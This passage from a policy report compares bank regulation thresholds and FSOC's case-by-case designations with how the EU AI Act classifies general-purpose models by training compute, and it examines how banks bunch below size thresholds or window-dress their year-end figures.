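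The new weight for funding has a similar weakness. The Federal Reserve intended funding to make up 20 per cent of method 2 scores in 2015, but the share was 30.7 per cent at the end of 2016 and still 28.9 per cent at the end of 2024. The proposal would restore the intended 20 per cent. But the Federal Reserve arrived at that figure by giving every category an equal share, not by measuring the damage that unstable funding causes, so 30 per cent was not necessarily too much. Replacing the ratio with a dollar amount is easier to defend, because a bank could no longer reduce its funding score by adding risky assets.

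Michael Barr, who had directed the review of SVB, cast the only vote against the proposals. He called the surcharge changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that they would save the G-SIBs about $60 billion in capital, according to Schroeder (2026), in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*. Bowman, who led the work, said capital would remain robust and requirements would better match risks. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the whole package would lower capital requirements for Category I and II banks by 4.8 per cent, but that figure includes changes unrelated to the G-SIB score.

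The scoring changes were not yet final at the start of December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the board to vote on the wider capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the surcharge rule "shortly" but gave no date. Until the Federal Reserve finishes the rule, the 2015 coefficients and the year-end figures still determine how much extra capital the eight American G-SIBs must hold.

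## Case-by-case designation after a numerical filter

The Basel Committee scores large banks by formula and lets officials change the result only in exceptional cases. Congress chose nearly the opposite method for insurers, finance companies and other nonbanks. Under section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a nonbank comes under the Federal Reserve's supervision only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) studies and designates it, not automatically when it crosses a numerical threshold. For several years FSOC used numbers only to choose which companies to study, much as Bommasani and colleagues later suggested for AI. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and by October 2018 none of them was still designated.

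The EU AI Act also combines a numerical threshold with official judgement, but it relies more on the threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP comes under the stricter rules unless its provider persuades the European Commission that it is an exception.

### What section 113 requires

FSOC brings together the heads of the main federal financial regulators, with the Treasury secretary as chair. According to FSOC's proposal in the Federal Register (2026), a designation needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury secretary. When all ten voting seats are filled, that means at least seven votes.

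The members must find that the company meets at least one of two standards:

- Material financial distress at the company could threaten US financial stability.
- The nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could threaten US financial stability.

FSOC relied on the distress standard in all four cases. The Act leaves open whether FSOC must also consider how likely the distress is, and this later became a central issue in court.

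Congress required FSOC to consider a list of factors, including the company's debts relative to its capital, its reliance on short-term funding, its off-balance-sheet exposures, its dealings with other large financial firms, and its importance as a lender. FSOC must also consider how much other regulators already supervise the company, and whether it owns its assets or manages them for clients. The Act sets no weights or minimum values for these factors.

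A company that receives a proposed designation has 30 days to request a hearing before FSOC votes again, though FSOC can skip the notice and hearing in an emergency. After a final designation, the company has another 30 days to challenge it in federal court. The judge can review only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means whether FSOC considered the important issues and gave adequate reasons. FSOC must review each designation at least once a year.

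### The three stages of 2012

In April 2012, FSOC issued guidance on how it would use these powers. In stage 1 it looked for companies with at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets that also met at least one of five other tests.

| Stage 1 test | What it was meant to find |
|---|---|
| At least $30 billion of credit default swaps written on the company | Firms whose default would trigger large payments between others |
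| At least $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities | Firms that owe a lot on derivatives |
| At least $20 billion of total debt | Large borrowers |
| Total assets at least 15 times equity | Firms with little capital to absorb losses |
| Short-term debt of at least 10 per cent of total assets | Firms that could lose their funding quickly |

(A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a named borrower defaults.) For example, an insurer with $60 billion of assets, $6 billion of equity and $18 billion of debt would pass through the filter if $7 billion of that debt was short-term, because short-term debt would then be almost 12 per cent of its assets. If only $5 billion was short-term, it would not pass through unless it met one of the derivatives tests.

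In stage 2, FSOC analysed the remaining companies using public information and data from their regulators. In stage 3, it notified the company and asked for confidential information, and only then could it vote on a proposed designation. In February 2015, FSOC added procedures for telling companies earlier that they were under review.

A bank that crossed the $50 billion threshold had to write resolution plans and take stress tests, while a nonbank that crossed the same threshold and met another test only got a closer look. Wrongly including a company at stage 1 therefore took little more than FSOC staff time, so a crude filter did less harm. Wrongly excluding one was also less serious than under an automatic threshold, because FSOC reserved the right to examine companies that did not meet the tests.

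### Four companies

| Company | Designated | FSOC's main concerns | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| American International Group (AIG), an insurer | July 2013 | Its size, its links to other firms, and sales of assets if customers withdrew money | FSOC removed it in September 2017 |
| GE Capital, the financing arm of General Electric | July 2013 | Short-term borrowing from money market funds, and its role as a lender | FSOC removed it in June 2016 |
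| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | Sales of assets if customers withdrew money, and losses at other firms | FSOC removed it in October 2018 |
| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | Sales of assets if customers withdrew money, and losses at other firms | A federal court set the designation aside in March 2016 |

AIG was the easiest company to justify designating, because the government had already rescued it in 2008. It had sold insurance against losses on mortgage securities to banks around the world, and it could not meet their demands for cash. GE Capital's problem was more like a bank's, because it made long-term loans and funded them partly with commercial paper, which is short-term debt that lenders can decline to renew.

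The argument about Prudential and MetLife was harder to settle. Some life insurance policies and annuities let customers take out their money early. FSOC feared that if many did so at once, the insurer would have to sell bonds quickly and push down the value of bonds held by others. Roy Woodall, the FSOC member appointed for his insurance expertise, voted against both designations. Critics pointed out that many customers pay a penalty for leaving early and that state regulators can suspend withdrawals. Those are good reasons to expect a run on an insurer to be slower than the run on SVB, but they do not rule one out.

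FSOC removed GE Capital after the company had sold most of its lending businesses, cut its assets by more than half and reduced its short-term borrowing. AIG was also much smaller and simpler than it had been in 2008, but much of that change came before its designation, and three FSOC members voted against removing it. Prudential had more assets when FSOC removed it than when FSOC designated it, and FSOC's view of the danger from customer withdrawals had changed more than the company had.

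### Why the court set aside MetLife's designation

MetLife sued in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in its favour on 30 March 2016. She held that FSOC had made three errors.

In its 2012 guidance, FSOC said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. When it reviewed MetLife, it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences. An agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge and explain the change, and FSOC insisted that it had not changed anything.

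FSOC had interpreted a threat to financial stability to mean one severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. Judge Collyer found that the council had added up other firms' exposures to MetLife without properly estimating how much those firms would lose.

FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court required the EPA to consider costs before deciding that a regulation was appropriate. She reasoned that designation might even weaken MetLife by imposing large costs on it.

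Judge Collyer ruled that FSOC had not justified its decision, but she did not find that MetLife was safe. Two of the three errors she identified were departures from FSOC's own guidance. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether she was right about the Act.

The requirement to assess the likelihood of failure is debatable as policy. The Basel method deliberately leaves likelihood out, and likelihood is very hard to assess. Supervisors had years of confidential data on SVB but still rated it well until shortly before it failed. If an authority must show that failure is likely before it can act, it will often be too late to make the company safer.

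### Guidance that changes with the administration

FSOC replaced its guidance in December 2019, under the first Trump administration, and dropped the stage 1 numbers. It replaced the guidance again in November 2023, under President Biden. On 25 March 2026 it proposed largely returning to the 2019 approach, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The US Treasury announced that the vote to publish the proposal was unanimous.

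| Issue | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC first try to deal with the risky activity? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it compare costs and benefits? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it assess how likely distress is? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How bad must a threat be? | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

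Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), another law firm, connects the requirements on cost and likelihood to the MetLife ruling. FSOC therefore wants to restore conditions it had resisted in court, this time as its own policy.

Under an activities-based approach, FSOC looks for a risky product or practice across the market and asks the existing regulators to deal with it. For example, if many finance companies relied on the same unstable funding, their regulators could tighten the rules for all of them. FSOC argues in the Federal Register that designating one company can distort competition with others in the same business. Dealing with the activity also reduces the chance that it will move to a less regulated firm. This argument is serious because the G-SIB data show business moving to banks that the Basel Committee does not score. But the approach depends on regulators having the necessary powers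 and being willing to use them, since FSOC can make public recommendations but cannot compel them to act.

Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would use market prices, accounts and past failures to assess a company's vulnerability, assuming a weak economy and stress across the financial industry. It would not have to conclude that distress was "reasonably likely", so the proposal is slightly less demanding about likelihood than it first appears. FSOC would also have to quantify costs and benefits where it reasonably could, including effects on the price and availability of credit. The costs to a company are fairly easy to estimate, but the main benefit is a lower chance of a rare crisis, which FSOC concedes is hard to quantify. FSOC will therefore tend not to act unless its members give enough weight to benefits they cannot measure.

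Before designation, FSOC would add a step after its preliminary review. It would identify changes that the company or its regulators could make, and would generally expect them to deal with the risk within 180 days. FSOC acknowledges that the new requirements could delay action when designation would have worked better. It bases its paperwork estimate on one company a year, at 20 hours in total, so it evidently does not expect to use the power often.

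FSOC was still working on the final guidance in July 2026, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). For FSOC's 29 September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes only on the budget and the previous meeting's minutes. Until FSOC adopts a new version, the 2023 guidance remains in force.

### How the EU classifies a model

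Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls under the rules for systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The compute threshold creates a presumption that a model has them, so it is a proxy for a judgement about what the model can do.

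Article 52 then sets out the procedure, which the European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it.
2. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
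3. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, it rejects them and the model stays under the stricter rules.
4. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The notification deadline can fall before the model is finished. Developers have to plan and allocate computing power before a large training run, as recital 112 of the Act explains (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). A developer that commits to a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in January already knows it will cross the threshold, even if training continues until June. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the Commission may expect notification before training ends. The developer then has to argue about a model it cannot yet fully test, and may have only forecasts to offer.

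The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 put the burden of proof on the provider and limit the arguments it can use. According to Technology's Legal Edge, reducing the risk is not enough to rebut the presumption. For example, adding a filter that blocks questions about weapons would not be enough, because the underlying model keeps its capabilities.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model of any size on the basis of the criteria in Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The annex lists seven criteria:

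- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or an estimate based on cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results on capability tests, including its adaptability, autonomy and access to tools
- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

The annex gives a number for only one of its seven criteria. It presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so the European Commission does not have to find that a model meets all seven. The Commission has also explained that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models that run AI agents. A developer can give a model new tools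 after training with very little additional compute.

These criteria mix different kinds of evidence. Parameters, data and compute describe what went into a model and are further proxies for capability. Capability tests measure danger more directly, while the number of users indicates how widely a problem could spread, much as size and interconnectedness do in the Basel score. But Annex XIII, like section 113, assigns no weights to its criteria, so two officials could examine the same model and reasonably disagree about whether to designate it.

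The scientific panel gives outside experts a formal role that section 113 does not. It has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. It may issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. It must give facts and reasons, as the European Commission's *Article 90* page sets out. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a copy of the panel's rules, requires at least a simple majority of the members to agree. With 60 members, that means 31. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to designate the model.

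### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The scientific panel had held its first meeting by the time the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and the Commission did not name the developers that received them. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

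These requests concerned whether providers were meeting their duties, not which models should be subject to them. The Commission does not appear to have announced a designation below the threshold by early December 2026, and no qualified alert or successful rebuttal seems to have become public. The comparison is therefore between four completed FSOC cases and a largely untested procedure.

### Speed and evidence

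FSOC made its first designations three years after Congress gave it the power. It moved MetLife to stage 3 in July 2013 and designated it 17 months later. In the EU, by contrast, the presumption applies as soon as a model meets the condition, and the provider has two weeks to report it. The Commission has to make the slower individual judgment only if the provider objects or the model is below the threshold.

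Most of the difference comes from who bears the burden of proof. FSOC had to show that MetLife's distress could threaten the financial system, whereas a provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP has to show that the model does not present a systemic risk. This makes it easier for the Commission to act when the evidence is uncertain, but it also makes the choice of number more important, because an arbitrary threshold determines which side has to prove its case.

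For a model below the threshold, the Commission is in much the same position as FSOC, since it has to assess the model and explain its decision. New models come out every few months, so an inquiry as long as FSOC's into MetLife could end after developers had moved on to a newer one. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to designate a model or to answer a provider's arguments.

### Courts and politics

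A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. It would gain little by challenging the arithmetic, but it could argue that the Commission ignored good evidence about its model. A designation under Annex XIII looks more open to challenge, because it depends on how officials weigh several dissimilar criteria. The MetLife case suggests that the Commission should be careful about what it promises in its guidelines. If it promises to use a particular kind of evidence and then decides without it, a company has an obvious ground for a challenge.

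FSOC's use of its statutory power to designate firms depends heavily on who is in government, because the Treasury secretary, who chairs it, can veto any designation. Its members can also change its guidance without Congress, though FSOC has committed since 2019 to asking for public comments first. In 2026, FSOC acknowledged that changing its approach again could create uncertainty for markets.

The EU's presumption is less exposed to political pressure because it applies without a vote. Officials still choose whom to investigate and how firmly to enforce the rules. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé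 Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, thought the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". Pressure like Trump's could easily discourage the Commission from designating an American model below the threshold, because the Commission could not say that the law required it to.

### Whether an exit route makes firms safer

A company that can leave the stricter regime by becoming less dangerous has a reason to do so. GE Capital is the best evidence for this among FSOC's four cases. It sold businesses and replaced short-term funding, and FSOC released it within three years. General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance, so the evidence is imperfect. MetLife announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its American retail business, and gave regulation as one of its reasons, but it won in court before doing so. Prudential's case shows that a company can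 also leave the regime by waiting for officials to change their minds.

The 180-day step that FSOC proposed in 2026 would let a company exit before designation, rather than after it, by fixing a specific problem. The chance to avoid years of supervision would give the company a strong incentive to do so. However, FSOC would not directly supervise the company afterwards, so it would need another regulator to make sure the problem did not return.

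The EU gives providers of models above the threshold much less opportunity to escape the classification. They cannot reduce the compute they have already used, and safeguards do not rebut the presumption. They can avoid it only by training with less compute or by showing that the model is less capable than its training compute would indicate. Providers of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII have a somewhat better chance, because they can request a reassessment after six months if they have objective, detailed and new reasons. Removing a model's access to tools could count, for example, since access to tools is one of the criteria.

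The Commission has good reason to be stricter than FSOC was with GE Capital. GE Capital had sold its businesses and could not quickly buy them back, whereas a developer can switch off a safety filter in a moment. If the filter had released the developer from the stricter rules, the developer would no longer have the same legal duty to keep it on. The drawback is that a developer gets no relief from the stricter rules for making a capable model safer, so any incentive to do so has to come from the rules themselves.

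## How firms behave near a threshold

GE Capital shrank after FSOC designated it. A bank that faces an automatic threshold can adjust much earlier, because it knows the cutoff years in advance. It can keep its assets just below the threshold or push them well above it by buying another bank. The evidence that American banks have done both is fairly strong at $10 billion and weaker at $50 billion.

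### Why banks stop short or jump

Suppose new duties cost each bank with at least $50 billion of assets $10 million a year. A bank with $49.9 billion that adds another $200 million of assets would have to bear the whole cost. If it earns 1.6 per cent a year on its assets, about average for American banks, the extra assets bring in only $3.2 million, so the bank is better off turning the business away.

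The bank could also merge with another to move well past the threshold in one step, since the duties take the largest share of profit just above it. The $10 million would take 1.2 per cent of the bank's profit at $51 billion, but only 0.6 per cent at $100 billion. A bank with $70 billion has little reason to change, since shrinking to $50 billion would probably cost it far more than the duties.

Both responses depend on many duties starting at the same size. If each duty started at a different size, or increased gradually as the bank grew, a bank would save much less by stopping its growth at any one point.

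### The crowd below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act put banks that reached $10 billion in assets under the supervision of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and required them to run yearly stress tests. The act's Durbin Amendment also capped the fees these banks could charge merchants for debit card payments.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, examined whether banks kept their assets below this threshold and the one at $50 billion. They used quarterly reports from 2001 to 2019 for American banks with at least $1 billion of assets, about 40,000 observations. One of their measures is the number of banks just above a given size divided by the number just below it. A low ratio means banks are crowding below that size.

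| Assets | Ratio before Dodd-Frank | Ratio after Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (threshold) | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| $20 billion | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| $30 billion | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| $40 billion | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| $50 billion (threshold) | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The ratio at $10 billion fell by more than half, and nothing similar happened at $20 billion, $30 billion or $40 billion, so an attraction to round numbers alone does not explain the fall. The evidence for a threshold effect is weaker at $50 billion. The ratio there fell by about a third, but it was already low before the Act, and the ratio at $20 billion fell by about a quarter even though there was no threshold there.

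### Where the $4.16 million figure comes from

Alvero and colleagues used the crowding to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, each bank has a size it would prefer if there were no threshold. A bank whose preferred size is slightly above the threshold stays below it, while one that would prefer to be much larger accepts the rules. Between them is a marginal bank that does equally well either way. If T is the threshold and M is the marginal bank's preferred size, the cost of the rules as a share of annual profit is:

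cost = 1 − (1 + ln(M ÷ T)) × (T ÷ M)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers used the extent of the crowding to estimate M at about $10.97 billion for the lower threshold and $52.4 billion for the upper one. The formula gives a cost of 0.41 per cent of profit at $10 billion and a further 0.11 per cent at $50 billion.

A bank would give up almost 9 per cent of its assets to save 0.41 per cent of its profit because the last assets it adds earn it very little. It has to pay more to attract the money that funds them. Stopping slightly short of its preferred size therefore costs a bank little profit. Even light duties can cause visible crowding just below a threshold, so crowding alone is not evidence that the duties above it are heavy.

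A bank with $50 billion of assets has to follow the rules that begin at both thresholds, so the researchers added the two percentages:

$50 billion × 1.6 per cent × 0.52 per cent = $4.16 million a year

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in the Review of Financial Studies, compared this with the salaries of 52 additional compliance officers. The same figure is in the slides they presented at a Federal Reserve research conference two years earlier (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021).

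Zywicki misreads the study in giving $4.16 million as the cost of crossing the $50 billion threshold alone. By the study's percentages, that threshold adds about $0.9 million a year, and the rules that begin at $10 billion add the other $3.3 million. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the $0.9 million, calculated from the study's standard error, runs from about $0.1 million to $1.6 million.

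Zywicki also writes that the estimates leave out the revenue banks lose under the Durbin Amendment, which seems wrong too. The total burden is calculated from what banks give up to avoid it, so it should include lost card fees as well as salaries and paperwork. For the same reason, the $4.16 million is an estimate based on banks' behavior rather than a figure from their accounts.

The researchers found no significant rise in legal, data processing or advisory expenses in the accounts of banks above $10 billion compared with smaller banks, though one of their two tests found a small rise in auditing costs. The rules could still be expensive, because the cost of holding more capital does not appear as an expense, and the banks with the most to lose from the rules may have stayed below the threshold.

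Industry surveys and other published estimates of the cost of Dodd-Frank are much higher, at between 0.9 and 9.9 per cent of profit. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate their answers to win lighter rules. This is plausible, but the figures are not quite comparable, because a survey may include the cost of rules that apply to every bank, while the crowding reflects only the additional burden at a threshold. The highest estimate came from a survey of just ten banks.

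### What the studies can attribute to the rules

The 2018 changes offer a good check on whether the rules caused the crowding. Congress removed most of the duties that started at $50 billion but kept the cap on card fees that starts at $10 billion. Over the next six quarters, the estimated cost of crossing fell from 0.11 per cent of profit to almost nothing at $50 billion, and from 0.41 to 0.22 per cent at $10 billion. This is what one would expect if banks had been avoiding the rules, although six quarters is a short period and few banks are near $50 billion.

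However, we can't tell from the cluster of banks below $10 billion which rules they were avoiding. They may have been avoiding the cap on card fees, which has nothing to do with financial stability, rather than the stress test. The estimate for $10 billion is therefore a poor guide to what safety rules cost, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a threshold that triggers different duties.

The studies also measure only costs. A rule that costs a bank $4 million a year may be worthwhile if it makes a bank failure less likely, but researchers can't tell whether it does from the number of banks just below the threshold.

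There is less evidence about the current thresholds. In early 2025, five regional banks were within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold, and six more were just below $100 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Some may well have been holding back, but a count at one date, without a comparison with earlier years or other sizes, is not enough to tell whether banks were avoiding a threshold or had not reached it yet.

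### Crossing the threshold by merger

Most banks that approach $10 billion do not stay below it for good. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, looked at 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015. Only three remained below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

The researchers compared banks near the threshold with banks of other sizes, before and after Dodd-Frank. After the Act, banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. During the slowdown, they earned a lower return on assets. When they did buy, they chose larger and riskier banks than before. The same researchers, Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, report in their policy brief *Bright Lines* that banks approaching the threshold also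 paid more for their acquisitions.

These results suggest another explanation for the cluster of banks below $10 billion in assets. Alvero and colleagues describe banks that shrink to avoid the rules, while Ballew and colleagues think many banks in the cluster are waiting until they can cross the threshold quickly through a merger. The model behind the $4.16 million estimate does not include mergers. In their slides, Alvero and colleagues note that only about two banks with between $10 billion and $13 billion in assets took part in a merger in a typical year, but that may not be a small share of the banks in such a narrow range.

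Researchers also disagree about whether borrowers suffer. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the threshold expanded their lending more slowly than smaller banks and charged more on large loans shared by several lenders. Ballew and colleagues found no such change in small business lending or in loan interest rates more generally. In their data, banks mainly held back on buying securities. If Ballew and colleagues are right, crowding below the threshold does less harm to the local economy than critics of thresholds suggest.

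A more recent study, *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?* (Marsh and Jacobs, 2026), covers banks that filed reports in every quarter from mid-2010 to the end of 2024. Banks near a key Dodd-Frank threshold grew faster than others on average, mostly by merging. Those that relied only on their own business grew more slowly.

Among banks that started with less than $10 billion in assets, those that made at least one acquisition grew by nearly 300 per cent over the period, compared with about 150 per cent for the rest. Buying another bank makes the buyer bigger, and Marsh and Jacobs point out that the buyers may also have had better technology or management. Banks merge for many other reasons, such as a retiring chief executive with no successor. The threshold probably affected the timing and size of some mergers, but there is no good estimate of how many would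 not have happened without it.

There is even less evidence at higher thresholds. Ballew and colleagues counted only 25 acquisitions by banks around $50 billion in their sample, and four by banks around $250 billion.

If banks often respond to a size threshold by merging, the threshold can partly work against its purpose. A bank that stays at $9.9 billion is at least no larger than it would otherwise have been, but one that buys a risky competitor to spread its compliance costs becomes larger and more complex, which the stricter rules are meant to guard against.

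### Shrinking at the end of the year

Banks can also shrink a measured quantity around the reporting date and restore it afterwards, a practice called window dressing. This does little to change a bank's category under the tailoring rule, which uses averages over four quarters. But several indicators in the American G-SIB score still depend on the amount on 31 December.

The eight American G-SIBs reduce the notional amount of their privately negotiated derivatives every fourth quarter, which lowers their capital surcharges considerably. Most of the reduction is in interest rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments calculated on a notional sum. Banks can cancel swaps that offset each other, lowering the notional amount but leaving their risk almost the same.

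For example, suppose a bank has €40 trillion of derivatives, out of €522 trillion for all the banks in the Basel sample. If it cuts its derivatives by a tenth in December, its score under the international formula falls by about five points. This matters only if the bank is near the boundary of a bucket, where the cut can lower its capital requirement by half a percentage point.

Some business may slow down at the end of the year anyway, so a December dip alone does not prove window dressing. The evidence is stronger for derivatives, because the dip is larger at G-SIBs than at other large American banks and grew after the surcharge took effect in 2016. Banks already reported derivatives every quarter before then, so researchers can compare the dip before and after the surcharge. Quarterly figures for many of the other indicators only begin in 2016, so a dip in one of those could have started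 before the surcharge did.

The fixed coefficients in method 2 make the American score easier for banks to manage. A bank can predict its surcharge and work out how much it needs to cut before the end of the year, which it cannot do exactly under method 1.

Reporting rules also affect how banks behave. There is evidence that foreign banks in the United States reduce their repo business, a form of short-term borrowing and lending against securities, at the end of each quarter, while American banks do not. This seems to be because the two groups have different reporting requirements. A bank that must report both an average and a quarter-end figure gains less from a brief reduction, because supervisors can compare the two.

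Supervisors want G-SIBs to reduce their scores, as long as the reduction lasts. Using data banks had reported since 2010, Libertucci and colleagues found that G-SIBs had changed their balance sheets broadly in line with the rules' incentives. They also cite earlier research which found that less profitable G-SIBs became less systemically important relative to similar banks outside the regime, while more profitable ones did not. However, the official scores use year-end figures. Complexity, the category that includes derivatives, accounts for much of the fall in G-SIB scores since 2013, so some of that fall could reflect larger temporary reductions each December rather than a lasting change.

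Averaging over the year is a remedy for temporary year-end cuts. If a bank cuts its derivatives by a tenth for only the last week of December, its daily average for the year falls by about 0.2 per cent. To lower the average by a tenth, it would have to keep the cut in place all year. Averaging does not fix an indicator that measures risk poorly, though, because a bank could still cancel offsetting swaps permanently and get a lower score with almost the same risk.

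The Basel Committee consulted on using averages in March 2024. Any change it makes applies to banks only through national rules. In the United States, the surcharge proposal of March 2026 includes averaging, but the Federal Reserve had not finalized it by the start of December.

### Whether AI developers do the same

An AI developer whose planned training run is close to a legal threshold could have the same kind of incentive as a bank to stay below it, but there is no public evidence that any developer has chosen the size of a run for this reason.

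It would also be hard to detect. Alvero and colleagues had thousands of bank reports from years before and after the rule, all using the same measure. AI developers train far fewer large models, and outsiders often have to estimate the compute. Those estimates usually leave out some of the work that counts towards the EU threshold, so an outsider may not be able to tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

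A fall in training compute would not prove that developers were avoiding a threshold, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Developers also have a reason to choose smaller models, since a model with half as many parameters costs roughly half as much to run.

Suppose a developer replaces a model that has 200 billion parameters with one that has 100 billion, and trains both on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute falls from 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 9 × 10^24, which takes the new model below the EU threshold. A developer that expects millions of users might make the same choice even without the AI Act, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

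To show convincingly that developers are avoiding the threshold, researchers would have to find many models just below 10^25 FLOP and few just above it, with no similar pattern before the EU AI Act or at other round numbers. The evidence would be stronger if lawmakers raised the threshold and the cluster below the old one then shrank, as the cluster of banks below $50 billion did after 2018. For a single model, the developer's internal records of why it chose that amount of training compute would be better evidence than the compute figure.

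## Keeping a threshold up to date

A bank can cross a fixed dollar threshold just by growing as fast as the economy. As prices and output rise, the threshold covers banks that are ever smaller relative to the economy. Compute thresholds go out of date much faster. Developers train larger models each year, so more models cross a fixed threshold, while better methods let models below it reach abilities that once required more compute.

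### How a fixed dollar amount tightens

Nominal GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year at that year's prices, so it rises with both output and inflation. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, an analysis on Risk.net, calculated that scaling the 2019 tailoring thresholds by nominal GDP would raise them by 41.8 per cent. A bank that had $80 billion of assets in 2019 and grew at the same rate would now have $113 billion. It would have entered Category IV even though its share of the economy had not changed.

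| Threshold set in 2019 | Scaled up by 41.8 per cent | What the unchanged threshold equals in the 2019 economy |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of assets | $142 billion | $71 billion |
| $250 billion of assets | $355 billion | $176 billion |
| $700 billion of assets | $993 billion | $494 billion |
| $75 billion on another risk indicator | $106 billion | $53 billion |

These figures depend on the dates chosen. Reuters put the scaled value of the highest threshold at around $960 billion, which implies growth of 37 per cent. The economy has also kept growing, and one more year of 5 per cent growth would raise the three asset thresholds in the table to about $149 billion, $372 billion and $1,042 billion.

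Nominal GDP grew by about 37 per cent between 2010 and 2018, so indexing the original $50 billion threshold to GDP would have raised it to roughly $69 billion. Most of the increase to $250 billion was therefore a policy decision to apply strict supervision to fewer banks, rather than an update for economic growth.

In December 2025, the OCC proposed an even larger change, raising the threshold for its own detailed risk management standards from $50 billion, set in 2014, to $700 billion. According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*, the number of organisations covered would fall from 31 to five. The increase is fourteenfold, while nominal GDP has less than doubled since 2014. The OCC's main reason was that such prescriptive rules suit only the largest and most complex banks, which is an argument about risk and has little to do with inflation.

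### The bank threshold plans of 2026

In her January speech *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) suggested nominal GDP as a simple index for thresholds. She also questioned whether regulators should rely on asset size alone, and mentioned business model and risk profile as possible additions. In June testimony to Congress, Bowman (2026) complained that "small, low-risk banks that simply grow with the economy" end up under rules designed for much larger ones.

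The day before she testified, two trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, wrote to the Federal Reserve. They asked it to raise the tailoring thresholds to reflect growth and inflation since 2019, to index them automatically, and to consider broader changes, including to the number of categories. They called the recalibration "urgently necessary" because new capital rules were on the way, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026). ABA Banking Journal reports that those rules would lower common equity requirements for Category III and IV banks by 5.2 per cent in total, so the banks were less concerned about the overall level of capital than about who would face the strictest rules.

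On 25 September Reuters, citing four unnamed people, reported that the Federal Reserve planned to raise the $700 billion threshold closer to $1 trillion and to move the starting point for some of the duties that begin at $100 billion closer to $150 billion. U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist would gain the most room to grow before reaching the upper threshold. Zions and Western Alliance could pass $100 billion without taking on every duty that now starts there.

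The Federal Reserve can change the thresholds it set in 2019, but not those Congress set in 2018. Under the reported plan, a bank with $120 billion in assets could therefore be exempt from several requirements on capital planning, liquidity and reporting, but would still have to take the stress test.

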